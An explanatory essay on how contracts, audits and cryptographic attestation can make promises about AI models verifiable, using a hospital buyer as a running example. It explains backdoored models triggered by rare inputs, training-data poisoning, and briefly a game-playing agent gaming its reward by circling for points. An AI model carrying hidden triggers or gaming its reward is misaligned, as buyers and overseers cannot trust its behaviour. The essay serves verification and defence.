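# What Properties of an AI Model Can a Contract Make Verifiable?

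## What does it mean for a property of an AI model to be verifiable?

Hospitals, companies and governments now buy AI models, or access to them, under contracts in which the supplier makes promises about the model, such as where it came from and how it behaves. Such a promise protects the buyer only to the extent that a court, an arbitrator or an auditor can establish whether the supplier kept it. Economists have studied the general problem since the 1980s in the theory of incomplete contracts. More recently, computer scientists have built tools that let a supplier prove certain facts about a model to outsiders.

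Suppose a hospital buys access to a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, and uses it to summarise patients' notes. In the contract, the supplier promises that the model is version X, that it was trained only on licensed data, that it has no backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), and that it is safe. A year later, the hospital suspects that all four promises are false and sues.

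For "version X", the hospital needs evidence about what ran on machines it has never seen, on past dates, and it has only notes and summaries. For "licensed data", it needs the training data, the licences and some reason to believe that the supplier handed over the data it actually used. The absence of a backdoor is harder to prove, and even ten thousand clean summaries prove very little, because backdoors are built to have no effect on ordinary input. For "safe", the hospital has to persuade the judge what the word means before it can prove anything. Kornhauser and MacLeod (2010), in *Contracts between Legal Persons*, separate a court's work into finding the facts, interpreting the contract and imposing a remedy. "Version X" is mostly a problem of fact, while "safe" has to be interpreted before the court can turn to the facts.

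### Observable and verifiable

A fact is observable when a party to the contract knows it, even if that party can't prove it to anyone else. It is verifiable when someone can prove it, at acceptable cost and with acceptable error, to a third party who can enforce the contract.

Economic models usually assume that a court can observe verifiable facts perfectly and at no cost, and cannot observe unverifiable facts at any cost. Kornhauser and MacLeod call this classification "very extreme" and judge fact-finding by its accuracy and cost. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, treat a fact as nonverifiable when proving it at trial costs more than the contract term is worth as an incentive. The same fact about an AI model could therefore be verifiable in a $50 million contract but not in a $50,000 one.

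AI researchers use "verifiable" more loosely. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely, though they warned that some important claims cannot be verified. Their standard is sensible for public debate, but a judge, who has to decide for one side, needs a stricter one.

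*A Characterization of Verifiability and Observability in Contracts* (Dimitri, 2018) defines both terms mathematically. Let *T* be the set of situations that can really occur, and *C* the set of situations the parties had in mind. When a situation *t* occurs, an observer considers some set *P(t)* of situations possible, and is sure of an event *A* if everything in *P(t)* lies inside *A*. The event is observable if there could be an observer who is sure of *A* when it happens and only then. For the event to be verifiable, the court must meet this condition and also be sure, in every situation, whether it is sure of *A*. This added requirement represents the court's duty to justify its verdict. Dimitri proves that a contract is observable exactly when *C* lies within *T*, and verifiable exactly when *C* equals *T*. Every verifiable contract is therefore observable, but not every observable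 contract is verifiable.

The hospital can fall into this gap quite easily. Say its contract provides for two situations, normal service from version X and an outage, and the supplier in fact runs a cheaper, compressed copy of version X. A court that has only those two situations to choose from can justify neither. (Dimitri's own example is a wage contract written for high and low effort, and a worker who makes a medium one.)

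Dimitri's definition requires only that a capable court could exist, and it counts a fact as verifiable however expensive the monitoring device would be. But that price is the main consideration for someone deciding what contract to sign.

The gap between *C* and *T* is one form of what economists call incompleteness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a complete contract as an enforceable agreement that fixes what follows from every action in every state of the world. All real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they leave out situations that matter or cover them in terms no enforcer can check. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that needs pure coal from the mine next door. Coal can have many impurities, and the parties cannot list in advance the ones that will matter. If ash turns out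 to be the problem ten years later, the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal with a high ash content.

"Safe" in the hospital's contract works much like "pure" in the coal contract. Scott and Triantis would call it a standard rather than a rule, and they compare a promise to deliver a ten-pound widget with a promise to deliver one of "merchantable" quality. A court can settle a dispute about weight just by choosing between witnesses, but to judge merchantability it must first decide which measurable things count as signs of it, relying on the two parties' self-interested evidence. Commercial contracts often use vague terms anyway, because they cost less to draft and most contracts never reach a court.

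### Who knows the fact

When a promise is unverifiable, it matters a good deal who does know the truth, and people often run the possibilities together.

Sometimes both parties know that a model has got worse but can't prove it. For example, the hospital's doctors and the supplier's engineers can all see that the summaries got worse after an update in March, but nobody kept the old outputs and the contract has no measure of "worse".

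Sometimes only the provider knows which model a client is getting. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can silently route requests to a cheaper model while the client sees only prompts and responses. In its test data, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds on 61 percent of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 50 percent, but Opus costs about 3.4 times as much to run. A provider that substituted Sonnet for Opus would save most of its running costs, and a client who saw a run of failures could not easily tell the substitution from bad luck.

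Sometimes neither party to a contract knows whether the model has a given property. If an outsider slipped poisoned examples into the training data, the model may have a backdoor that its developer doesn't know about. The developer could then promise in good faith that the model has no backdoor, even though it does.

These situations call for different remedies. Better records would settle the dispute about the March update. They help less against the silent swap because the supplier keeps them, so the hospital needs evidence that the supplier cannot forge. When nobody knows the fact in question, even an honest supplier has nothing to disclose. One clause can also cover more than one of these situations. A clause about backdoors, for example, covers those the developer planted, which only the developer knows about, and those an outsider planted, which neither party knows about.

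### What "the model" refers to

The word "model" in the contract could mean the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. It could also mean the product of a particular training run, or the service the hospital uses, which combines the weights with filters, other software and a prompt of standing instructions that the hospital never sees. A supplier can rewrite that prompt and deliver noticeably different summaries without changing any weights. Whether this breaks a promise to supply "version X" depends on which meaning of "model" the contract uses.

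Existing legal definitions do not settle this. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms and 43 of models. Many of the model definitions were vague or derivative. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

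That boundary has mattered in real disputes. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that components of the app had caused the model to produce the material. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let it return after OpenAI added disclosures to the service, although the data may well have remained in the model's weights.

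The parties can avoid the ambiguity by listing the parts of the system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a public manifest for an AI system that scores grant applications, with separate fingerprints for the model, the scoring rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs them. A hospital could attach a similar list to its contract so that "version X" covers the prompt as well as the weights.

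### Tools for producing evidence

Those fingerprints are the simplest of the technical tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single character gives a different one, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. In a commitment, the supplier publishes the fingerprint of its weights or training data, usually after mixing in a secret random number so that nobody can guess the contents and check the guess. The supplier keeps the file private but cannot later substitute another without detection.

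*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to training records. The developer signs statements about the data, code, settings and hardware behind a model and ties them to the fingerprint of the released file. Customers can then check that the statements belong to the exact file they have, but this check doesn't establish whether the statements were true when the developer signed them.

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates to protect the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. An attestation is a statement, signed by that hardware, that identifies the software and data loaded into the environment. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a scheme in which a developer and an auditor load a model and a set of tests into such an environment, run the tests, and publish the results with fingerprints of the weights and the code. They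 can do this without having to show the weights to the auditor or the tests to the developer.

A zero-knowledge proof can do something similar with mathematics instead of a trusted chip. The supplier proves that it ran a stated computation correctly without revealing anything else about the private inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the committed data or weights and get the result with a proof. The survey treats proofs of training as early prototypes.

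### Five kinds of claim

How much these tools help depends on what the supplier is claiming. Claims about a model fall into five kinds:

1. Identity: the service runs these weights, with this prompt and these filters.
2. Process: the developer produced the weights by this procedure.
3. Data: the training data came from these sources, under these rights, and included (or excluded) this material.
4. Measured behaviour on stated inputs: on these 5,000 notes, the model left out a drug allergy in at most twenty summaries.
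5. Behaviour on all inputs: the model never leaves out a drug allergy, whatever the note.

The hospital's "version X" is a claim about identity, and its "licensed data" is a claim about data. "No backdoor" and "safe" are claims about behaviour on all inputs, which are harder to verify because a signature or a proof can attest only to a computation that somebody has performed, and nobody can run a model on all inputs. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting properties of large generative models, covers training, evaluation and inference (the running of the finished model), all of which are computations that took place on a machine. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> ways to fill a hundred-word note. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but they can't be ignored, because a backdoor's trigger may be gibberish too.

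Proving how a developer trained a model is not enough to show that the model is safe, because we lack a science that connects training methods to behaviour, and a cryptographic proof cannot supply one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that training records might show whether a developer used reinforcement learning, or trained the model to follow a particular written constitution. It also says that knowing whether the developer used reinforcement learning may not be very useful by itself, and that models may not have precisely defined goals to verify.

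### The objection that everything is verifiable

Some economists think the distinction between observable and verifiable facts is a mistake. Lind and Nyström (2007) argue in *“Observable” and “verifiable”* that no contractual term is unverifiable in principle, and that when a fact turns out to be hard to prove, the parties chose to leave it that way.

Lind and Nyström start from a stock example, a university teacher whose effort colleagues can observe but a court supposedly cannot verify. In their account, the colleagues saw that one teacher updated the handouts, while another copied an exam from another university's website and drew complaints from students that the lectures seemed unprepared. The documents still exist, the students can testify, and a professor who foresaw a lawsuit could have kept computer logs and installed cameras before hiring anyone. Some Swedish construction firms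 similarly photograph equipment at each step of installation, because other material will later cover it. Lind and Nyström also use an argument from the philosopher Donald Davidson that people learn a word like "effort" from public examples, so a term with no connection to public evidence could not have a meaning.

Much of this seems right, and it applies to AI. A supplier can publish a commitment to the training data on the day training begins, just as a builder can photograph the pipes before the wall goes up. But the argument is strongest where both parties already know the fact, since whatever informed them can usually inform a court. Where only the supplier knows it, the supplier also controls what evidence is recorded. Where nobody knows it, there may be no evidence yet, and Lind and Nyström accept that without evidence the parties are no better placed than the court. Davidson's point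 does not help the hospital much either. The difficulty is finding the trigger among 10<sup>400</sup> notes, since everyone understands what a backdoor is and would recognise one on seeing it.

Lind and Nyström also treat verifiability as a matter of degree, worth paying for only until more of it costs more than it is worth. Given that, the disagreement is mostly about how useful it is to call a property verifiable "in principle". A hospital that cannot afford the evidence it needs to prove its case will lose.

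The evidence also doesn't have to be perfect. *Completing Contracts in the Shadow of Costly Verification* (Choi and Triantis 2008) shows that parties can base incentives on a court's judgment as long as that judgment is correlated with what the supplier did. So the questions for any promise about a model are what evidence exists, what its error rates are, how much it costs, and whom the buyer must still trust.

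A check has a detection rate, the probability that it flags a supplier in breach, and a false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags one that complied. Suppose one supplier in fifty swaps models, and a test flags 90 percent of those that swap and 5 percent of those that don't. The probability that a flagged supplier swapped models is then only about 27 percent, far below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts generally require. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the probability rises to about 65 percent, which is high enough for the hospital to meet that standard.

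A dispute in Texas illustrates all four questions. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that drafts and summarises clinical notes, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (the rate of seriously false or misleading output) of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In September 2024 the state's attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its rate. The two sides settled without a financial penalty.

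The claim is hard to check, even though it is stated as a precise number. To support it with 95 percent confidence, a reviewer would have to compare about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with the patients' notes and find no severe error in any of them. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The reviewer would also need to know what Pieces meant by "severe". The settlement addresses this problem. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that the company must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have a third-party auditor substantiate them. A hospital that relies on the auditor has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, as well as whoever picked the summaries for the auditor to read.

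## What happens to a contract when a property cannot be verified?

When such evidence costs more than it is worth, the damage starts long before anyone sues, because both sides can foresee which promises nobody can enforce and spend less on work they expect to go unrewarded.

### Hold-up

Suppose the supplier could spend $400,000 adapting its model to the hospital's notes, with their local abbreviations and odd templates, and this would make the service worth $600,000 more to the hospital. Both sides could gain, because the work creates $200,000 more than it costs. But no court could tell a well-adapted model from a badly adapted one, so the parties cannot write a price for good adaptation into the contract and must negotiate it after the work is done. By then the supplier has spent the $400,000, and no other customer has any use for the work. If the supplier expects to split the extra $600,000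 evenly with the hospital, it will not do the work, because it would receive $300,000 and lose $100,000.

Economists call the squeeze hold-up, and the missing work under-investment. The hospital can face hold-up too. If it rebuilds its records system around one supplier's model, the supplier can raise the price at renewal.

A price fixed in advance does not solve the problem, because the supplier would collect it even for a badly adapted model. The hospital could reserve the right to refuse a bad model, but then it could also refuse a good one and ask for a discount. Oliver Hart and John Moore analysed contracts of this sort in 1988. Tirole (1999) points out in *Incomplete Contracts* that they assumed a court cannot find out who is at fault when a trade falls through.

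### The right to decide

When parties cannot specify what should happen, their contract can still say who decides. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of ownership on this idea in 1986. In their account, an owner may use an asset in any way that an earlier contract, custom or the law does not rule out. These leftover rights affect later bargaining. An owner who can walk away with the asset gets a better deal, and so has more reason to invest beforehand.

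Tirole illustrates the theory with a research unit that works for one customer. The unit's effort *e* is the probability that it produces a useful innovation, and this effort costs the unit *g(e)*. The innovation is worth *V* to the customer. The parties cannot describe the innovation in advance, but they can agree who will own the patent. Suppose *V* is $8 million and *g(e)* is 5*e*² million dollars. The parties' combined expected profit is highest at *e* = 0.8, where a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in.

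If the unit owns the patent, it can sell the innovation for half its value, $4 million, and it chooses *e* = 0.4. If the customer owns the patent, it uses the innovation for free, so the unit makes only the minimum effort it can get away with, say *e* = 0.1. The customer expects to gain $0.8 million (a tenth of $8 million) if it owns the patent and $1.6 million if the unit does. The customer therefore does better by giving up the patent, although even then the unit makes only half the ideal effort.

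With different numbers, the customer should own the patent, especially if the customer must also invest. Hart and Moore extended the theory in 1990 to many people and many assets, and found that ownership should generally go to those whose investments matter most. For the hospital, the equivalent rights include holding a copy of the adapted weights, refusing an update and keeping an old version in service.

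### Measured and unmeasured work

Often a court can verify only part of what the buyer wants. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying for that part can leave the buyer worse off.

Suppose the hospital pays a bonus of $20,000 for each point the model gains on a benchmark of medical exam questions, and an engineer can gain one point with a week's work. The engineer could instead spend that week looking for notes on which the model omits a drug allergy. That might be worth far more to patients, but nobody measures it. Without the bonus, the supplier might have divided its engineers' time sensibly, out of professional pride or the hope of a renewal. But now it gives up $20,000 for each week an engineer spends on safety work, and a larger bonus would discourage that work even more.

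Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat fee can be the best contract even when one task is perfectly measurable. Another remedy is to split the work between a team that earns bonuses for the benchmark and a separate team that searches for dangerous errors at a fixed salary. This reasoning applies only when the two tasks compete for the same time. If reading notes carefully also raised the exam score, the bonus would encourage safety work.

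A similar problem arises in AI training, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the theory of incomplete contracts to it. They were concerned with how to design an AI system's objectives, not with sales contracts. In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, much as a complete contract would for a worker. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

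Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield traced such failures to the same causes that leave contracts incomplete. Designers cannot think of every situation, and covering more of them costs money. Designers would also like to reward some things that no known training method can reward, just as some facts that matter to a contract cannot be verified by any court. They concluded that flawed reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should work out how to design well despite them.

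They also stressed how much human contracts rely on the institutions around them. Someone who contracts to buy 100 pounds of peas doesn't need to specify that the peas should not be rotten, because law and custom fill the gap. They proposed research on AI systems that could fill gaps in their instructions in a similar way. In the hospital's lawsuit, a judge could use implied terms to decide what the supplier owed, but would still need evidence of what the supplier did.

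### How large a penalty has to be

Imperfect evidence can still support a promise if the penalty is large enough. Suppose safety work costs the developer *c*. An audit flags skipped work with probability *q*<sub>1</sub> and falsely flags completed work with probability *q*<sub>0</sub>. A flagged developer pays a penalty *D*.

A developer that does the work pays *c* and expects to lose another *q*<sub>0</sub>*D* to false alarms. One that skips the work expects to lose *q*<sub>1</sub>*D*. If the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average gains and losses, it does the work when *c* + *q*<sub>0</sub>*D* is no more than *q*<sub>1</sub>*D*, or

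(*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>)*D* ≥ *c*.

The deterrent depends on the gap between the audit's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. An audit that flags 90 percent of cheating developers is nearly useless if it also flags 89 percent of honest ones. The table assumes that the work costs $1 million and the false-alarm rate is 5 percent. Its last column adds a $3 million liability cap, a clause that limits what the supplier can owe.

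| Detection rate | Penalty needed | Honest developer's expected loss to false alarms | Most expensive work that a $3m cap can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2.2m | $0.11m | $1.35m |
| 6% | $100m | $5m | $0.03m |
| 5% | No penalty works | – | Nothing |

With the 50 percent audit, the developer still has a financial reason to keep its promise under the $3 million cap. A $2 million cap would remove that reason, because skipping the work would add only $900,000 to the developer's expected penalties, less than the $1 million it saves. With the 6 percent audit and the $3 million cap, skipping the work adds only $30,000. Removing the cap may not help much, since a developer with $10 million in assets cannot pay a $100 million penalty even if the contract requires it. If the audit flags honest and dishonest developers equally often, the cap makes no difference, because the penalty would not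 deter a developer from skipping the work even without a cap.

Very large penalties cause problems even when the developer can pay them. An honest developer facing the 6 percent audit has to charge $6 million for $1 million of work to break even. If the hospital receives the penalty, it gets the extra $5 million back on average, but it then has a strong incentive to trigger false alarms. Common-law courts also generally refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the interest they protect.

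The parties can sometimes do without an audit by tying the developer's payoff to the system's results. In *A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI*, Yoo and Giannetti (2024) study a user who cannot see how much effort a developer puts into aligning a system with ethical objectives. Under their contract, the developer receives all the benefits the system produces and pays the user a fixed sum. A risk-neutral developer then chooses exactly the effort that the user would have specified if effort were visible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the general version as selling the project to the agent, and add that the agent must not be short of money.

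That condition is serious for safety, where the benefit is mostly harm that does not happen. Suppose safety work costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1 percent to half a percent. The work prevents $2.5 million in losses on average, so a developer that bears the whole loss will do it. If the developer's liability is capped at $3 million, the work saves it only $15,000, so it won't do the work. Yoo and Giannetti's model has no cap, and it also requires benefits that both sides can measure and base a payment on.

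### Getting the parties to report the truth

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, challenged the assumption, made in the theory so far, that a fact the court cannot verify is of no use in a contract. They argued that if both parties know the fact, a contract can give them reasons to report it truthfully, and the court only has to enforce payments that depend on the reports.

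Maskin and Tirole applied the argument even to events that nobody can describe in advance. A hospital and a supplier may not know which improvements will matter in three years, but they can still expect that some improvement will be worth, say, $2 million to the hospital and cost the supplier $500,000. Maskin and Tirole observed that economists' models already assume this much foresight, because the people in them choose investments by calculating the expected payoffs. The parties can therefore write the contract using numbered options with known payoffs, and later report which real option matches which number. Under fairly general conditions, and if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, they do as well as they would have with a full description.

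The difficult part is getting honest reports. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) works through an example of a scheme that John Moore and Rafael Repullo invented in 1988. We can adapt the example to a hospital buying a model, with the paper's figures in millions of dollars. The model is worth $14 million if it is good and $10 million if it is poor. Both sides know which it is, but the court does not. The aim is for the hospital to pay what the model is worth.

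1. The hospital announces "good" or "poor". If it announces "good", it pays 14 and the matter ends.
2. If it announces "poor", the supplier can accept a price of 10 or challenge the announcement.
3. If the supplier challenges, the hospital pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the model for 6. If it buys, the supplier receives both the 6 and the fine. If it refuses, the supplier must pay a fine of 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the model.

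Suppose the model is good but the hospital announces "poor". If the supplier challenges, the hospital loses the fine whatever it does next. It then gains 8 by buying the model for 6, or 7 on average from the coin toss, so it buys. The supplier will challenge because it then collects 15 instead of 10. The lie therefore leaves the hospital with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, while the truth would have left it with 0.

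Now suppose the model is poor. After a challenge, the hospital gains 4 by buying and 5 on average from the coin toss, so it refuses. The supplier ends up with half of 10 minus the fine, or −4, so it never challenges an honest announcement. In theory the hospital always tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. The court never has to find out whether the model was good.

### Renegotiation and doubt

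These schemes rely on threats to do something wasteful, which the parties may later agree not to carry out. In Tirole's research unit example, suppose the contract promises the unit $6 million for a useful innovation that the customer accepts. The customer can refuse it as if it were worthless. Both sides would lose by leaving it unused, so they renegotiate and split the $8 million from using it evenly. Since the unit expects $4 million whatever the contract promised, its effort falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The problem is severe for software, because a supplier that has "lost" a sale can switch the service back on the next morning.

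Maskin and Tirole answered that people rational enough to use such a scheme should also, in principle, be able to find a way to bind themselves not to renegotiate. They also proved that, in the models economists typically use, the scheme still works with renegotiation if the parties are even slightly risk-averse.

Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. According to Tirole, their result depends on the parties having many goods they might trade. But he also describes work by Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch showing that, when an investment mainly benefits the other party and the contract can be renegotiated, the best possible contract is, under certain conditions, no better than having no contract. A supplier's safety work, which mostly benefits the hospital and its patients, looks like an investment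 of this kind.

Aghion and colleagues found a different weakness. The scheme depends on each side being certain of what the other knows. Suppose each side has very good but imperfect evidence about the model's quality, and the hospital's evidence is much better than the supplier's. The hospital sees evidence that the model is good but announces "poor". If the supplier expects honest announcements, it concludes that the hospital saw evidence of a poor model, trusts that evidence over its own, and does not challenge the announcement. The hospital then pays 10 instead of 14 for a good model.

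A tiny doubt is enough for this. In one version of their example, with good and poor models equally common, the two sides' evidence disagrees only about 2 percent of the time. Even so, a supplier with favourable evidence who believes the hospital's was unfavourable should be about 99 percent sure that the model is poor. Aghion and colleagues prove that shrinking the doubt towards zero does not restore the hospital's honesty, even approximately. They also construct a second pattern of doubt in which the hospital always announces "poor" and the supplier never challenges.

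Their general theorem covers every such step-by-step scheme that has finitely many possible moves and is meant to make the price follow the quality. In each scheme, some arbitrarily small doubt allows a bad outcome. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, responds by considering a narrower class of doubts, because each party usually knows its own preferences better than anyone else does. That assumption is reasonable for many goods, but in an AI contract the hospital's valuation may depend on facts about the model that the supplier knows better.

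### The schemes in the laboratory

Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening tested such a scheme in *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014), with 280 students at the University of Melbourne across all versions of the experiment. A seller chose between low effort, which cost 30 and produced a good worth 120 to the buyer, and high effort, which cost 120 and produced a good worth 260. The buyer saw the value and announced a number between 100 and 300, in steps of 20, with higher numbers meaning a higher price.

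The seller could accept that price or challenge the buyer's announcement. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 250 and could then buy the good for 5 more than the announced value. If the buyer accepted this offer, the seller received the fine. If the buyer refused, the seller also paid 250 and there was no trade. In theory, sellers would choose high effort, buyers would announce 260, and each side would earn 70, compared with 50 for the buyer and 40 for the seller without the scheme.

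The students playing buyers instead typically announced slightly less than the true value, and sellers often did not challenge these small lies. When sellers did challenge, buyers rejected the offer about 80 percent of the time, which left both sides with a fine and no trade. After ten rounds, the students could choose in each further round whether to keep the scheme, and in most cases at least one member of the pair opted out.

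A buyer who is angry about being challenged may reject a profitable offer to punish the seller. Suppose a buyer announces 240 for a good worth 260 and, after a challenge, is offered it for 245. If the buyer rejects the offer, the buyer gives up only 15, but the seller loses 745, because the seller loses the price and the buyer's fine and has to pay a fine too.

Fehr, Powell and Wilkening quantify this in the *Online Appendix* (2021) to the published version of their study. In their model, this buyer retaliates if willing to give up about 2 cents to take a dollar from the seller. A seller who expected retaliation would still challenge only if willing to give up about $1.27 for each dollar the buyer lost. Most people who resent being cheated probably fall between those figures. The students had completed a questionnaire two weeks before the experiment, and buyers who reported a strong inclination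 to punish hostile acts told more small lies.

Changing the incentives did not help much. When the experimenters gave buyers a stronger incentive to be honest, only 35 percent of pairs kept the scheme. When the experimenters lowered the fine, 36 percent kept it, and buyers told the truth only 34.5 percent of the time and still rejected 65 percent of offers after small lies. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) also found frequent lying in a related experiment, even when both sides knew the good's value for certain.

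The published study, *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021), gives more reason for hope. It describes a new scheme that achieved high rates of honesty and efficiency. The scheme makes sellers feel aggrieved exactly when they ought to challenge. Maskin and Tirole's idea can therefore work with real people, at least in a laboratory, but the designer has to know a good deal about how people react to unfair treatment. Companies and their lawyers may also be less vengeful than students, or more tolerant of small losses.

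### Facts that the parties do not share

All these schemes rely on a fact that both parties know. In the hospital's case, the March update might be such a fact, but not an undisclosed switch to a cheaper model.

Suppose the supplier must announce which model it runs, and the hospital may challenge the announcement but sees only the summaries. If one supplier in fifty swaps models, a hospital that challenged without evidence would be wrong 49 times out of 50 and would be fined each time it was wrong. If it never challenged, a dishonest supplier could swap models without risk. Neither party could report a backdoor that both were unaware of.

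Maskin and Tirole assume that both parties learn the facts. They conjecture that even if one party knew more, describing events in advance would still bring no advantage, though the hidden knowledge would cause problems of its own. Aghion and colleagues show that ownership becomes useful again when only one party learns a good's value. A seller who owns the asset has an outside option, which can bring investment close to the efficient level when a contract without one cannot.

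### Paying for evidence

How verifiable a fact is depends partly on how much the parties spend, which economists call endogenous verifiability. The hospital and supplier could spend money on drafting to replace "safe" with a limit on how often the model omits a drug allergy, measured on notes that an auditor picks at random. Scott and Triantis describe this as a choice between spending on drafting now and spending on a trial later.

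In the enforcement condition, the better clause widens the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. If it turns the 6 percent audit into the 50 percent audit, a promise that was unenforceable under a $3 million cap becomes enforceable. If the safety work costs $1 million and is worth $4 million to the hospital, the two sides gain as long as drafting and evidence cost less than $3 million. But a precise clause also brings back Holmström and Milgrom's problem, because the supplier may now work on drug allergies and neglect wrong doses.

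The parties can also pay for a second inspection. *Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues) gives the example of a company that buys computer code from an AI service and cannot see which model wrote it. Checking whether the code compiles is nearly free but reveals little, while hiring an expert to read it costs more and reveals more. The contract specifies which results of the compilation check will lead to an expert inspection and what the service earns in each case.

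Sometimes a property can be verified, but the inspection costs as much as the two sides stand to gain from the deal. In one example, the service can use a weak model at no cost and produce nothing of value, or spend 1 on a strong model and produce code worth 2. A free check gives the same result either way, and an inspection that reveals which model was used costs 1. If the two sides trusted each other, they would have 1 to share. Without trust, the buyer pays 1 for the strong model and 1 for the inspection, and has nothing left.

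How much the buyer needs to inspect depends on how many ways the service can cheat. If the service chooses among three models, some optimal contract has the buyer inspect after at most two of the free check's possible results, however many there are. When the service has many options, finding the best contract can be computationally intractable, because the buyer has to choose a set of inspections that detects every profitable way of cheating.

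Inspecting at random is cheaper. A company might read 10 percent of the code and pay generously when the inspection goes well. Garbuz and colleagues show that, in theory, the buyer can always save more by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment for a good result. Taken to the extreme, the service is promised an enormous sum that it will almost certainly never receive. They get a sensible optimum by assuming either that the buyer may not pay more after an inspection than it would have paid without one, or that it cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance.

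When the incentive is a penalty, a liability cap sets a similar limit. Suppose the hospital uses the 50 percent audit to enforce $1 million of safety work. Under a $3 million cap, the hospital must run the audit at least 74 percent of the time to deter the supplier from skipping the work. If the supplier accepts a $10 million cap, 22 percent is enough. At $400,000 per audit, the higher cap cuts the expected cost of auditing from about $296,000 to $89,000.

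## Can a buyer prove which model it is being served?

The hospital never holds the model's weights, so it can't check "version X" by computing their fingerprint. With the weights, this should be the easiest of the hospital's four promises to verify, because a fingerprint identifies a set of weights exactly. Instead, the hospital sends a note to the supplier's API (the interface through which its software reaches the model) and gets a summary back. The supplier saves money whenever a cheaper model writes that summary.

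The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family, or a copy of the right model compressed by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The supplier could also use the real model for most notes and a cheaper one for the rest. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. The models that one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers on two benchmarks that a statistical test could tell apart from the official models' answers. A supplier can also run the right model but deliver less than the buyer paid for by letting it reason for a shorter time. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses this problem.

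Some differences are innocent. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that a provider may also watermark its output or implement a setting wrongly. Of the nine providers studied, only two disclosed changes that could affect the model's answers. If the contract identifies version X by the fingerprint of the full-precision weights, serving a compressed copy is a breach, but if "version X" is only a product name, the supplier has a decent argument that it may compress the model.

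### Attestation, step by step

A supplier that wants to be believed can run the model inside a trusted execution environment and have the processor sign a statement about what it loaded. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* sets out the procedure, which for the hospital would go like this:

1. Measurement. As the environment starts, the processor hashes the software that runs the model, the weights, the standing prompt and the security settings, and chains the hashes into a single value. A change to any of these changes the value.
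2. Challenge. The hospital sends a random number that it has never used before.
3. Signature. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key, for which the chip's manufacturer vouches in a certificate.
4. Check. The hospital checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, looks for its own random number, and compares the measurement with a reference value that both sides agreed on in advance.

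Without the random number, the supplier could save a statement from a day when it ran the right model and send it again whenever the hospital asked.

These four steps verify only the launch of one environment, but the hospital needs to verify its summaries. The environment therefore also creates its own signing key, which the attestation certifies, and uses it to sign the hash of each note together with the hash of its summary. The hospital can store these signatures and use them a year later to show a judge which summaries came from version X. The contract should also make it a breach to deliver a summary without a valid signature. Otherwise the supplier could run version X in one attested environment but process most of the notes elsewhere.

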